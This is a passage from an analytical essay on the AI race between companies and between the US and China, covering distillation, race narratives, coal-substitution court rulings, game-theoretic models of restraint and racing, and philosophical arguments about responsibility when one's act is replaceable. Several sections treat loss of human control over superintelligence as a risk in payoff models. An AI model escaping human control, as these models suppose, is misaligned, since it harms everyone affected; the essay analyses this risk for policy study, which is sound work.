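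Events in late 2026 provide a rough test. Anthropic and OpenAI began hiding their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data reaching distillers by 90–99%. Over the same period, the American government tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap between American and Chinese models, then three to six months, might grow to as much as nine. If the Institute for Progress is right, the gap should move towards 13 months as distillers lose access to data. If it stays near six, the sceptics will have the better case. The test is poor, though, because chips and data became scarcer at the same time. Distillers can also still get some data, because companies resell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, inside China,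 and when a model writes and runs code for a customer, its actions stay visible even if its reasoning does not.

ChinaTalk thinks coding is where China has borrowed most and where it is closest to the frontier. This could weaken its conclusion over time. AI research is mostly software work, so a laboratory that copies a good enough coding model can use it to do its own research. A follower might then depend less on the leader each year, and a slowdown that would have worked in 2026 might fail later.

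### Racing because the other side is racing

The circularity objection applies to governments as well as companies. The United States and China may each be building advanced AI because they expect the other to. Arbel and Tokson call the idea of an AI race a "hyperstition", meaning a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, which confirms what both believed.

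American officials talk as if there were a race. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). A lead of months is decisive only under a particular theory, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this theory, once AI can do AI research, whoever is ahead moves further ahead at an accelerating rate and can turn the advantage into weapons that no rival can resist, so a small lead at that point would be permanent.

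Critics of the race story dispute different parts of it. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line and that a lead brings only temporary benefits. They expect AI research to meet diminishing returns, as most technologies do, and rivals to acquire any new capability before long. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that superintelligence could be decisive, but they think racing towards it risks war and the loss of human control. They also say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models and in using AI across the economy, although DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk of building AI that matches human abilities generally.

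Some people who spread the story stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the AI war. Their interest doesn't make the story false, and Transformer acknowledges that some who tell it sincerely believe it.

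After Amodei's proposal, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Chinese telecoms expert told the state newspaper Global Times that "No company will actually slow down" and that American firms want others to slow while they keep running. Each expects the other side not to stop, and neither offers evidence of how the other side would respond to a slowdown it believed was real.

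### The strongest case that China would carry on

China's 2017 plan came before American companies began to talk of a race, so its ambition is not merely a reaction to theirs. Its government wants AI for growth and industry, which would be reasons to build it even if America did not exist. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and more of them now stay in China to work. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Beijing rejected Amodei's call for pacing, and the state-run China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, says that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A slowdown would also not take back the models China has already copied. Chinese laboratories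 might even depend on America today only because that is cheaper than doing the same work themselves.

Together these points make it very likely that China would continue, but they do not show that it would continue as fast, which the replaceability argument requires. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because, as a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him, copying Claude closes the gap but makes it hard to get ahead. Even Anthropic, which wants democracies to hold a commanding lead by 2028, expects China to be near the frontier by then only if American policymakers fail to act on chips and distillation. On that view, Chinese progress depends heavily on decisions in Washington.

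Chinese companies' progress also depends on Beijing's rules. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for them. The government was worried mainly about political content, not about losing control of AI. Still, it slowed its companies in the year after ChatGPT, when they had most reason to hurry, so it does not put speed above everything else.

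Qian doubts that better measurements would settle the matter in Washington. She asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. Someone who holds that view can accept every estimate of China's dependence and still refuse to slow down, because those estimates bear only on how much of the lead a given slowdown would give up.

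### Racing a rival that was not close

In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The original project began as a race with Germany to build an atomic bomb, but Germany turned out to be far behind. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

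The work continued despite the news. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and its leaders now had other uses for the bomb in mind, including the war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of the German threat, left at the end of 1944, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

The Soviet Union, the rival that did build a bomb, followed the American project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work. Spies later supplied details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. American work therefore sped up the Soviet bomb, though Soviet physicists were good enough to have eventually built one without help.

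The comparison with AI is only partial, because the Allies had very little information about Germany, whereas anyone can test the models that Chinese laboratories publish. A mistake as large as the Allies' is therefore less likely now. A secret government project could still exist, and Qian hears people in Washington ask whether China has some hidden advantage that the tests miss. The stronger lesson is that by the time people learn their rival is behind, they may have other reasons to finish.

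### What judges asked of the same argument about coal

Coal companies and the officials who approve their mines have used the replaceability argument in court. Its strongest form, perfect substitution (100% absorption), is the claim that if one mine does not produce the coal, another will produce the same amount, so total emissions will not change. Judges in three countries have had to decide what it takes to support this claim.

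*WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017) concerned leases for about two billion tons of coal at two Wyoming mines that produced around a fifth of America's supply. The Bureau, which manages federal land, had decided that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to national emissions, because power companies would buy the same amount elsewhere. The federal appeals court held that the Bureau had no evidence for this claim and that the claim contradicted basic economics, because withdrawing so much cheap coal would raise the price and lead power companies to burn less of it. The court ordered the Bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases.

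In *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019), a New South Wales court refused permission for a mine that would have produced coal for steelmaking. The company argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from new mines elsewhere. Chief Judge Brian Preston found that it had not proved this. He added that an unacceptable environmental effect does not become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might cause the same effect. He also had objections unrelated to the climate, such as the mine's effect on the landscape and the town.

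The Whitehaven judgment (2024) concerned a planned coal mine in north-west England that was to supply steelmakers. The minister who approved the mine had accepted that its effect on global emissions from steelmaking coal would be broadly neutral. The High Court quashed the permission, holding that the assumption of no net increase was legally flawed. The judgment followed a Supreme Court ruling from earlier that year, which required planners to assess the emissions from burning a fuel as well as those from extracting it.

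All three judges therefore rejected the unsupported claim that someone else would supply the coal, but they did not rule out substitution. Economists usually find that some occurs. The *Production Gap Report* (2019), by the UN Environment Programme and its partners, cited estimates that each barrel of oil left in the ground in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, which means that other producers replace 40% to 80% of the oil.

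Substitution may be closer to perfect for existing AI services than for coal. A mine has to dig more coal to replace a competitor's, but an AI company can serve a departed rival's customers by running more copies of a model it already has, if it can get the chips. Substitution may be weaker for new capabilities. Mines don't need each other's discoveries to dig, whereas much of the evidence about China suggests that trailing AI laboratories would slow down if the leading one did.

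The courts' standard of proof applies to AI better than the economics of their cases does. The American and Australian courts expected the side that relied on substitution to support it with evidence. By that standard, an AI company would have to estimate how long its rivals would take to reach the same capability without it, accounting for what they learn from its releases. A company that says only that others would build it anyway has offered about as little evidence as the Bureau did in Wyoming. ChinaTalk's analysis attempts a similar estimate for the American industry as a whole.

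## Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game and technology race

To decide whether to hold back, a company needs to know how fast its rivals would go without it, what they prefer, and what they expect it to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can test the objection that all actors may reason correctly and still end up worse off.

Actors can end up in a race that all of them would prefer to avoid in two kinds of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by racing whatever the others do. In an assurance game, each would rather hold back if the others do, and races only because it expects them to race. Much of the recent argument about AI is over which game governments and companies are playing, because trust is enough to end the race in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

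### Theories that defeat their own aims

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked when a theory about how to act fails on its own terms. Such a theory gives people aims; self-interest theory, for instance, gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. Someone successfully follows a theory when they choose the available act that best achieves the aims it gives them. Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them will be worse achieved than if nobody had.

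The ten diners who split their bill each followed self-interest, and all of them ended up worse off. Parfit calls such cases each-we dilemmas, in which each person does what is better by some measure, but together they do what is worse by the same measure. The people involved need not be selfish. Suppose each of two parents can either help their own child or give a larger benefit to the other's child. If both put their own child first, as ordinary morality requires, both children get less. A government that puts its own citizens' safety first may be in the same position.

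Parfit pointed out that a theory cannot fail in this way if it gives everyone the same aim. When a group achieves a shared aim as well as it could, no member could have served that aim better by acting differently, so every member has followed the theory. This offers only limited reassurance to developers who say they want only what is best for humanity, because people who share an aim can still collectively achieve it less well than they could have.

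### Whiff and Poof

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who both want the most good for everyone. Each has a button. If both push, the world gains 10 units of good. If neither pushes, it gains 6, and if only one pushes, it gains nothing.

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. If either had pushed alone, the total would have fallen from 6 to 0. Each has therefore chosen rightly given the other's choice, and the outcome is stable because neither can improve it alone. Yet the world is 4 units worse off than it could have been.

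Whiff should push if the chance that Poof will push is above 3/8, since pushing is then worth more on average. So two well-meaning people can end up in the worse outcome because each thinks the other is unlikely to push. Regan's remedy was for each person to join whoever else is willing to cooperate in producing the best result possible, given what the unwilling do. If nobody else is willing, this amounts to acting on one's marginal effect. Under this rule, a laboratory need not stop alone if its competitors are all committed to racing, but it should find out whether they are.

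### Two laboratories

The numbers in this constructed example show what one laboratory gets, counting everything it cares about, including the danger to itself.

| This laboratory | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 4 | 1 |
| Races | 3 | 2 |

Each laboratory does best by doing what the other does, so this is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither laboratory can do better by switching alone.

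If the other laboratory shows restraint with probability q, the expected payoff is 1 + 3q from restraint and 2 + q from racing, so restraint is the better choice when q is above one half. A laboratory that puts q at 40% expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from racing. If both put it at 40%, both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had shown restraint. Each can then correctly say that the other raced, but each raced only because it expected the other to.

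If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, restraint is still worth 1 + 3q, but racing is worth 2 + 3q, which is more at every level of trust. A laboratory would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it differs from the assurance game only in what a laboratory gets by racing against a rival that restrains. A pact that penalised racing could turn it back into an assurance game.

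Trust is harder to sustain among many laboratories. Suppose that restraint benefits a laboratory only if every rival also restrains, and that a laboratory will restrain only if it thinks this is more likely than not. If each rival independently restrains with a probability of 90%, the chance that all of them do is 66% with four rivals and 39% with nine. Ten laboratories could therefore each be 90% reliable, know this about one another, and all race. To restrain, each would need to see about a 93% chance that any given rival would restrain.

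This result is so bleak because it assumes that the rivals decide independently and that restraint is worthwhile only if all of them hold back. If all nine were following the same government's rules, they might well hold back together, and the joint chance could be close to 90%. If restraint were still worthwhile with one rival racing, the relevant chance would be that at least eight of the nine hold back, which is 77%.

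### "Race whatever they do"

People who defend racing sometimes try to do so without forecasting what rivals will do. They argue that if rivals race, we must race to avoid losing, and if rivals hold back, we should race to win. This is a dominance argument, which recommends an act because it is better in every case. The statistician L. J. Savage gave the example of a businessman who would buy a certain property if the Democrat won the next presidential election, and also if the Republican won. He should buy it without waiting for the result.

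The argument fails in an assurance game, because a laboratory does better to hold back if its rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, both halves of the argument are true, but the conclusion also requires that the laboratory's choice not affect whether its rival races, just as the businessman's purchase does not affect the election.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, where a lone racer gets 5, suppose the rival restrains with probability 70% if this laboratory restrains but only 20% if it races. The laboratory's expected payoff is then 3.1 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. With these payoffs, restraint is better whenever it raises the rival's chance of restraint by more than about 33 percentage points. A rival might respond like this because it watches the leader's decisions.

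Anyone who draws the two-by-two table assumes that the rival won't respond. A rival who watches and responds is playing a different game, with more options than the table shows. If two laboratories decide once, at the same time and in secret, neither can influence the other and the dominance argument is much stronger. Some decision theorists would still resist it where the two laboratories reason alike, since one's restraint would then be evidence that the other is restraining too. Others reply that evidence about a choice one cannot influence is no reason to act.

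### A race in which caution costs speed

Real laboratories can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

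A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning a little, but also makes a disaster a little more likely if it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful, while a higher μ makes them more careful, because safety cuts then matter less relative to skill. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so skill can add up to two points to a score and dropping every precaution adds one.

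| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Each team chooses the best level of safety given what the others choose, yet all of them could be safer if they agreed to be. With e = 1 and no information, a tenth team raises the chance of disaster only from 78% to 80%, so it can say that its entry hardly matters, even though there would be no risk with only two teams.

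Surprisingly, information about skill can increase the danger. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can see how much safety it can keep and still win, and a leader that is only just ahead will cut almost all of it. For some parameter values, though, public knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own skill. The result is a problem for people who want laboratories to be more open with each other, but it concerns only openness about who is ahead. Knowing that a rival is keeping its promise to be careful is a different kind of information, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

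The model is of little help in deciding whether to enter the race, because no team can choose to stay out. It also can't represent a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory, because e is capped at 1.

### The best matrix for racing

Advocates of racing think restraint is too dangerous to rely on. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher who disagrees, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". The commentator Hunter Ash argues that AGI differs from nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using and which deter rivals through the threat of retaliation. If building AGI is the same as using it, he argues, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

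The clearest formal version of this case is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organisation RAND. It models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

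Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, let A be 10, B be 2, x be 10% and c be 2. The left side is then 3.2, and each country's average payoffs look like this:

| This country | The rival keeps to the baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the baseline | 6 | 0.8 |
| Accelerates | 7.2 | 4 |

This is probably the best matrix that the racing side can offer. It accounts for the danger, and both countries know that they would be better off with 6 each than with 4 each. But holding back while the rival accelerates is a disaster, and accelerating against a cautious rival brings a gain. If c rises to 4, both countries get 6 at the baseline pace and a lone accelerator gets only 5.2, so the game becomes an assurance game. Even then, keeping to the baseline would be the better choice for each country only if it were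 more than 80% sure that the other would do the same.

The matrix's case for accelerating rests partly on the assumption that one accelerating country does all the damage, so a country adds no danger by joining a rival that is already accelerating. This builds the replaceability argument into the payoffs. If joining did add danger, it would have to lower a country's payoff by more than a further 3.2 before holding back became the better reply, so the conclusion would survive a modest correction. The model also assumes that one of the countries will build AGI, so it compares a fast race with a slower one and leaves out the option of stopping.

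Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint then holds only if it earns a country more per round than defecting would, by a margin large enough to outweigh the temptation to be first. With the numbers above, the margin needed is only about 0.13 a round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, but 1.2 if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore fairly easy to sustain while AGI seems far off, and hardest just before it arrives, when the danger is presumably greatest.

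### What the winner wins

In a classic arms race, a country that gets ahead can win. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that with AI the winner may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. She compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. Several papers have since tried to express this idea as payoffs in a game.

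Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from their opponents' payoff matrix and change it in three steps. They ask readers to consider only the ranking of the payoffs, not their sizes, so the last column, which shows how much trust would make restraint the better choice, is just an illustration.

| Step | Both restrain | Both race | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Trust needed |
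|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Racing adds many risks | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Certainty only makes it a tie |
| Cooperation has its own benefits | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Above one third |

Adding risks in the second row makes mutual racing worse, but each side still does better by racing. People who argue against racing often focus mostly on how terrible a race would be, even though a terrible race can still be a prisoner's dilemma. An argument against racing has to show either that a lone racer gains less than advocates of racing think or that mutual restraint is worth more than they think.

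The third row gives reasons for the lower gain. A small lead may not let a country dominate its rivals, who can steal its models, sabotage its data centres or catch up. A sudden jump in capability might give a decisive lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country can't use an AI it doesn't control to dominate others. The fourth row is less convincing. It raises the value of restraint from 3 to 5 because states that cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. But a state deciding today cannot count on those benefits unless the cooperation it is trying to bring about already exists.

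Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the assumption behind the dominance argument. Like Arbel and Tokson, they think racing provokes a rival to race, so a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They do not say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, since they consider such certainty unrealistic.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same kind of game by accepting the advocates' assumptions. Suppose superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. The greater that advantage, the more dangerous it is to pursue. A rival about to lose would have a reason to attack the project before it finishes. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic for its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people would hold power that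 democratic checks could not restrain.

In their matrix, each state gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival restrains itself is above 11%. They conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

An example in the same paper gives a much higher threshold. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence that it built. It also believes that if it does not build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it regards as just as bad as losing control, however the Chinese project turns out. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%, meaning it was more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. The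 thresholds of 11% and 90% differ almost entirely because of the value placed on racing and succeeding. In the example, success is as good as mutual restraint, whereas in the matrix even a lone racer gets only a fifth of what mutual restraint brings. Whether the superpowers can trust each other enough depends heavily on which of these valuations is closer to the truth.

### How bad a disaster has to be

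*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models the race as a game between two sides. A side gains W if it wins with a controllable AI and loses W if its rival does. Both sides lose D if the AI is uncontrolled, and both get 0 if neither builds. A side that races alone is certain to be first, so it gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, where p is the probability that its AI is uncontrolled. Racing against a restrained rival is therefore worse than restraint when p is above W/(W + D).

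If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50%, close to the figure Ash demands. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The writer notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China could hold.

That shows an agreement could be stable if each side were certain of the other, but the trust needed just above the crossover is still very high. In this model, restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival also shows restraint is above (1 − p)W/(pD). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 12% probability, each side needs to be about 81% sure of the other. If the probability is 20%, each needs to be only about 44% sure. Aschenbrenner's worry that a rival would break out of a treaty is therefore strongest when people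 think the danger is only moderate.

A commenter objected that winning might be at least as good as a disaster would be bad, because the winner could shape the whole future by its own values. The commenter added that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may personally gain a great deal from speed. If the benefit of winning also exceeds the harm of losing, and the risk of disaster is low enough, both sides would rather race than pause together. The race is then not a prisoner's dilemma, and the aggregation critique has to rest on the interests of people other than the racers.

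*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies a similar comparison to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to pause, with no such risk. Racing improves a state's chance of being first but doesn't guarantee it. The loss from a disaster, C, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, set at 1.

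Suppose the two states are level, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. The paper's formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if the other does.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The range above 8.9 does not appear in the forum post's main model, where a state always does better to race if its rival is racing. It exists here because joining the race adds the state's own risk without removing the rival's, although pausing makes it more likely that the rival wins alone. In the RAND model, joining the race does not add danger.

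The threshold of 1.6 is low. Under the forum post's formula, with the same 15% risk, disaster must be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The thresholds differ mostly because Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as a slower but perfectly safe route to the same prize, which each state still has an even chance of winning, so a state gives up very little by pausing. If pausing delayed superintelligence by decades, or did not make it safe, racing would look better than it does in their model.

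Their treatment of unequal states bears directly on the claim that a leader must keep racing because its followers will. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing, and that C is 2. The follower races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still does better to pause, because it keeps a 62% chance of a safe win and avoids the risk that its own racing would add. So even for a purely self-interested state, having a rival that will race regardless is not enough to justify racing. The choice also depends on the leader's position and its view of the danger. If the states were equal and C were still 2, they would be in an assurance game, and each would race if it expected the other to.

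### Racing and being in a race

Laboratories' behaviour doesn't show which game they are playing. They say they are racing, they spend as if they were, and few have stopped, but they would do the same in a prisoner's dilemma, in an assurance game whose players distrust each other, or if they had misjudged their own interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) compares the race to cities hurrying to haul wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities' hurry doesn't show that being first is good for any of them.

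The players may also be in different games. Grace noted in 2023 that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money. A company could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma where its government faces an assurance game. In the example of the two laboratories, if one would get 5 by racing alone and the other only 3, the first races whatever the other does, and the second's best reply is to race as well. An observer who saw both racing could not tell that one of them would have stopped if the other had.

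## Responsibility when no single act makes the difference

Even if a laboratory has judged its rivals correctly and stopping alone would change nothing, carrying on might still be wrong. The replaceability argument depends on the moral premise that an act is not wrong if it changes little. Philosophers have argued over that premise since the 1970s, often using weapons research as their example. Some reject it, while others accept it but think that people who say "it makes no difference" are usually wrong about the facts.

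### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague answers that the laboratory will continue even if he refuses, and that the post would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would advance the research faster.

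A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer for George, and he traces it to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. If all that matters is how the world turns out, then people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, even when a bad outcome would result from someone else's decision.

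Williams objects that this lets other people's projects decide what George does. George could have refused with a clear conscience if the zealous chemist had chosen another career, but because he didn't, George must work on the weapons he wants to abolish. People build their lives around some of their commitments, and Williams thinks it absurd to expect a man to drop one whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would have better results. He says this demand cuts the man off from his own actions, and calls it an attack on his integrity. His objection is not about the guilt George would feel. He argues that a consistent utilitarian would give that guilt little or no weight, since by utilitarian standards George would have nothing to feel guilty about.

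The replaceability argument treats the "someone else" as a fixed part of the situation, and Williams's other example shows why this is odd. Jim, a botanist, comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses and the captain says that Jim has left him no alternative, the captain is lying. Likewise, a company that builds a dangerous system after a rival declines to has made its own choice, which the rival's refusal did not force.

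But Williams supposes that Jim should probably shoot. He doesn't claim that integrity is always decisive, and he gives no rule for telling whether a case is like George's or like Jim's. Integrity also protects any commitment, whatever it is. A researcher who has built her life around creating intelligent machines could appeal to it as easily as George does, and one who merely suspects that faster AI is a bad thing gets little help from it. So Williams gives a good defence of people who refuse, but he does not show that everybody else must refuse too.

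### Glover's bandits

Two years later, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined how far the same excuse could be answered by looking only at consequences. His scientist also works on chemical weapons and admits that it would be better if nobody did, but says, correctly, that someone else would do the work if he didn't.

Glover starts with cases where each act makes a real but tiny difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they want to do it again, but some now have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can taste the difference that one bean makes, so one bandit suggests that each of them take one bean from every plate. They do this and leave, in Glover's words, "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility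 Closet, *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers go as hungry as they did the week before.

Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, an act too small to notice still does its fraction of the harm. If a hundred such acts make a noticeable difference, each causes a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It does not apply to all-or-nothing outcomes such as an election result, where a vote that neither makes nor breaks a tie does not affect who wins. It also does not answer the weapons scientist's argument. When a bandit stays at home, a hundred beans remain on the plates, but if the scientist turns down the job, somebody else takes it.

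Glover therefore turns to the side effects of the scientist's choice. The scientist might do something useful instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job intending to work as slowly as he could without being fired, the constant pretence might spread to the rest of his life. Glover also describes spirals, in which an effect reinforces itself. When people see others selling a currency, they sell too, and a small party that gains a few votes looks worth voting for. If others noticed the scientist refusing or accepting the job, that could start a similar spiral.

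Glover admits that these arguments do not always work. If the scientist has a large family, no other prospects and no influence over anybody, the side effects may favour taking the job, and Glover accepts that result. He says in effect that a man who let the prisoners die because he had read an interesting article by Williams would be keeping his own hands clean while nineteen other people lost their lives. Glover argues that we can admire a character that makes some acts unthinkable and still think that it sometimes leads to the wrong decision.

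Glover's essay ends with a problem that bears directly on AI. If people generally came to believe that harmful work is fine when it makes no difference, many would use the belief to excuse whatever they already wanted to do. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the essay, describes the resulting position as "esoteric" morality, meaning one best kept to a few people. Glover sees no contradiction in a principle that is true but better not advertised. AI companies, however, have made the replaceability argument publicly. If an employee accepts it after hearing his chief executive make it, that is a side effect the chief executive's own calculation probably left out.

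### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

Glover's method fails exactly when the replacement is perfect. Derek Parfit thought the mistake was looking at one act at a time. The second of what he called mistakes in moral mathematics is to assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count.

Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If only the effects of single acts matter, neither has harmed him. Parfit answers that an act may be wrong, even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

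Parfit applies the same principle to harms too small to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim, who ends up in severe pain. Then the torturers reorganise, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer now makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse, and the New Statesman (2025) observes that a prosecuting barrister could no longer say that any of them had. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. He believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer inflicts a great deal of suffering across the thousand victims. But he prefers to appeal to what the torturers do together, because people who deny that pain can worsen imperceptibly can accept that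 explanation too.

The principle he offers for the torturers applies when a group would cause suffering if enough of its members act, and the most suffering if they all do. Each member must also know this and believe that enough of the others will act. The knowledge condition matters a great deal for AI. A researcher who thinks that faster AI will do more good than harm does not meet it, however many colleagues she has. A researcher who thinks that the race is dangerous, and who justifies joining it by predicting that plenty of others will, comes close to admitting that she meets it, because believing that enough others will act is one of the conditions for blaming her.

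### Who belongs to the set

The hard part is deciding whose acts make up the set. Parfit tests this with a case in which only one of the torturers comes to work. The victims are already in natural pain, about as bad as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. The man presses his button once, as he would on a normal day and with the same effect on the victims, but no other torturers are acting with him. Parfit is inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, and knows many people who disagree. Glover's view of a similar case is closer to theirs. He is inclined to say that a person who ignores an appeal to save electricity does no harm if everybody else complies, because the total never becomes noticeable.

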